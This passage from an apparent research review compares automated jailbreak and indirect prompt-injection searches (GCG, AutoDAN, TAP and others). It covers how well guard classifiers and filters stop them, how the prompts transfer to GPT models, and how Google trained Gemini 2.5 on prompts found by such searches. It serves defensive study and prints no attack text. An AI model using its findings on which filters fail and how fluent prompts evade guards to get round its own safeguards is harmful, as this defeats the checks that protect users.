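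Fluency may even help a filter of this kind, because it makes the request clearer to the filter as well as to the target model. In 2023, the input filter on Microsoft's Azure service let through 90% of GCG's prompts and 79% of AutoDAN's. But gibberish doesn't reliably get past filters, since Llama Guard 3-1B also stopped all of GCG's successful attacks.

These results show how well a guard works against attacks that were not designed to evade it. An attacker can also optimise a prompt against a known guard model, which may then offer far less protection. Turbal and colleagues did not test whether prompts fitted to one guard also pass another, which is the most important question for a developer with a private guard.

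They also give no false-alarm rate for the guard, so a guard that blocked everything would score perfectly in their table. In the Gemini tests, Google used ShieldGemma, a model trained to moderate harmful content, to check prompts for hidden instructions. It detected 96% to 98% of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro but also flagged 31% of harmless prompts. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 64% to 89% of the attacks and flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The harmless examples were spam emails, which Google thinks resembled the content ShieldGemma had learned to flag. Google expects that training a classifier specifically on hidden instructions would reduce the false alarms.

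A classifier trained on the wrong kind of harm can also miss an attack. Zhang and colleagues planted documents that caused vague answers, then ran those answers through standard classifiers for harmful responses and for refusals. The classifiers found almost none of either, because a vague answer is neither harmful in the usual sense nor a refusal.

### Checking the action and not the text

Google's most effective filter on Gemini 2.0 compared the user's request with the model's planned action and did not take the attack text as input. If the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation and the model is about to change the calendar, something is probably wrong, however natural the invitation sounds.

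| Defence on Gemini 2.0 | Actor-Critic | Beam search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 75.0% | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| The model checks for an attack itself | 54.6% | 66.2% | 26.0% |
| Classifier that reads the untrusted text | 5.0% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that reads only the request and the action | 0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

These are success rates for the best text from each search, which ran with the defence in place. The last row is impressive because the attacker could adapt to the defence but still almost never succeeded. Making the hidden text fluent can't influence a classifier that doesn't read it, although the attacker might try to make the action itself contain a misleading message.

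This defence has a narrower use than the others because it needs an action to check. It suits assistants that send emails or edit calendars better than a chat model that only answers questions. It can also fail when the attacker's goal is close to the user's. If the user asks the assistant to forward work emails, forwarding them to the wrong address may look plausible. Google did not measure how often the classifier flags legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request.

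### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues searched for prompts on Vicuna-7B alone and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Azure. Each prompt had to pass Azure's input filter and get an answer from the model, and the answer had to pass an output filter. They measured success by checking answers for refusal phrases. They did not add a perplexity filter, so GCG was not penalized for producing unreadable prompts. The table shows the share of prompts left after each stage.

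| Stage | GCG on GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN on GPT-3.5 | GCG on GPT-4 | AutoDAN on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.0% | 79.4% |
| Answer from the model | 16.7% | 66.1% | 0% | 29.4% |
| Output filter | 12.8% | 58.9% | 0% | 28.9% |

AutoDAN clearly transferred better than GCG, but GCG was not run in its best setup for transfer. Zou and colleagues had searched for transferable suffixes on four open models at once, while this comparison ran GCG's search on only one.

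Guo and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with four open models as starting points and GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell below gives the success rate on GPT-3.5, then on GPT-4. Plain requests succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4.

| Model used in the search | *COLD-Attack* | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | Genetic AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 16% / 36% | 34% / 34% | 40% / 34% |
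| Guanaco | 26% / 34% | 18% / 30% | 60% / 36% |
| Mistral | 32% / 30% | 26% / 24% | not reported |
| Llama-2 | 30% / 32% | 12% / 24% | 42% / 46% |

By phrase matching, AutoDAN's transfer rate from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 was 62% in this test, close to the 66% that Zhu and colleagues found with the same measure. The rate according to the judge was only 34%, because almost half of the responses that phrase matching counted as successes didn't carry out the request. GCG's judged rates on GPT-3.5 were lower, at 10% to 16%, so fluent prompts kept an advantage in most cases.

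Both target models are long obsolete, and there is little newer evidence. Turbal and colleagues did not test transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that their planted documents, written to target open models, also worked on proprietary ones without further searching. Their test was small and covered GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making a model give vague answers is also easier than making it comply with a harmful request.

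### Why a prompt might transfer

Fluent prompts may transfer better because any large model has learned what a phrase like "Answer like a sailor" means. The effect of unrelated tokens may instead depend on details of one model's weights.

The other part of this explanation is that GCG's suffixes overfit to Vicuna. When the search used 25 requests, they worked at least as well as AutoDAN's on Vicuna but much worse on the GPT models. Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG made the suffixes far less improbable, but the transfer rate to GPT-3.5 fell from 16.7% to 12.2%. Text may have to be properly readable before its meaning can carry over, or perplexity may be the wrong thing to measure.

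Tests by Guo and colleagues suggest that fluency alone is not enough for prompts to transfer well to other models. On Vicuna, *COLD-Attack* and AutoDAN were about equal in both perplexity and judged success. On GPT-3.5, however, AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 16% for *COLD-Attack*. This is only weak evidence, because the difference amounts to nine requests out of fifty and disappeared on GPT-4.

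AutoDAN's prompts may also have had a strategy, such as a fictional setting or many detailed instructions. The genetic AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten prompts, had the highest transfer rates to GPT-3.5 from every model Guo and colleagues tried it on. If safety training leaves similar gaps in different models, a prompt that uses such a gap should work on several of them. Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation for their documents, which exploit safety-trained models' tendency to hedge when sources seem to disagree.

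Vicuna was trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, so it might resemble GPT-3.5 more than other open models do. AutoDAN's prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 best from Vicuna, but *COLD-Attack*'s transferred worst from it, so resemblance between the models can't fully explain how well prompts transfer.

Rewording a successful prompt helps show whether it works because of its strategy or its exact wording. In the Gemini tests, one defence had another model paraphrase the untrusted text before Gemini read it. After paraphrasing, the best beam-search text succeeded in 4.8% of tests and the best TAP text in 95.2%, because the paraphrase removed the random tokens but kept the readable instruction. Wording still matters, since 74% of TAP's texts succeeded less often when Google translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Part of this drop would occur with any change, because the texts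 that score highest in one test tend to score lower in the next.

The evidence favours shared strategies expressed in readable language, rather than low perplexity itself, as the explanation for transfer. An experiment could test this by writing each strategy in several ways, holding perplexity constant, and measuring which versions transfer.

### Training on the prompts a search finds

A developer can use the same searches to produce training data. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. TAP, Actor-Critic and beam search each found only a handful of successful texts. A language model then used these as examples to write thousands more, in many styles and for many situations. Google placed them in varied made-up conversations so that Gemini would learn to ignore hidden instructions in general, not just in a few familiar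 settings.

The training also needed examples of good behaviour, which Google obtained by adding to the prompt a warning not to reveal private information. It kept the responses in which the attack failed and the model did what the user had asked. Google then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemini to respond this way without the warning, and added reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that misused the email function but none that misused the calendar.

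| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

Resistance to random-token attacks carried over fully to the calendar. Resistance to readable attacks was weaker, and against TAP it hardly carried over. This is the clearest recent sign that fluency helps an attacker, although the two models differ in more than this training. Gemini 2.5 also follows instructions better, which Google found sometimes makes a model easier to attack.

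Google attributes the wider protection to the variety of its training texts, but it did not train a comparison model on less varied texts. Lee and colleagues had earlier compared training on varied and repetitive prompts, and their results support the idea more directly.

Old attack prompts are a poor test of such training. Google kept 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, where they succeeded 92% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 they succeeded only 18% of the time, but a fresh TAP search reached 94.6% on the calendar. A developer therefore has to run the search again after each round of training, and can add the prompts it finds to the next round.

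Training also works better when combined with other defences. On the calendar, TAP's success rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, which had both the warning and the training. A drawback of the warning is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.
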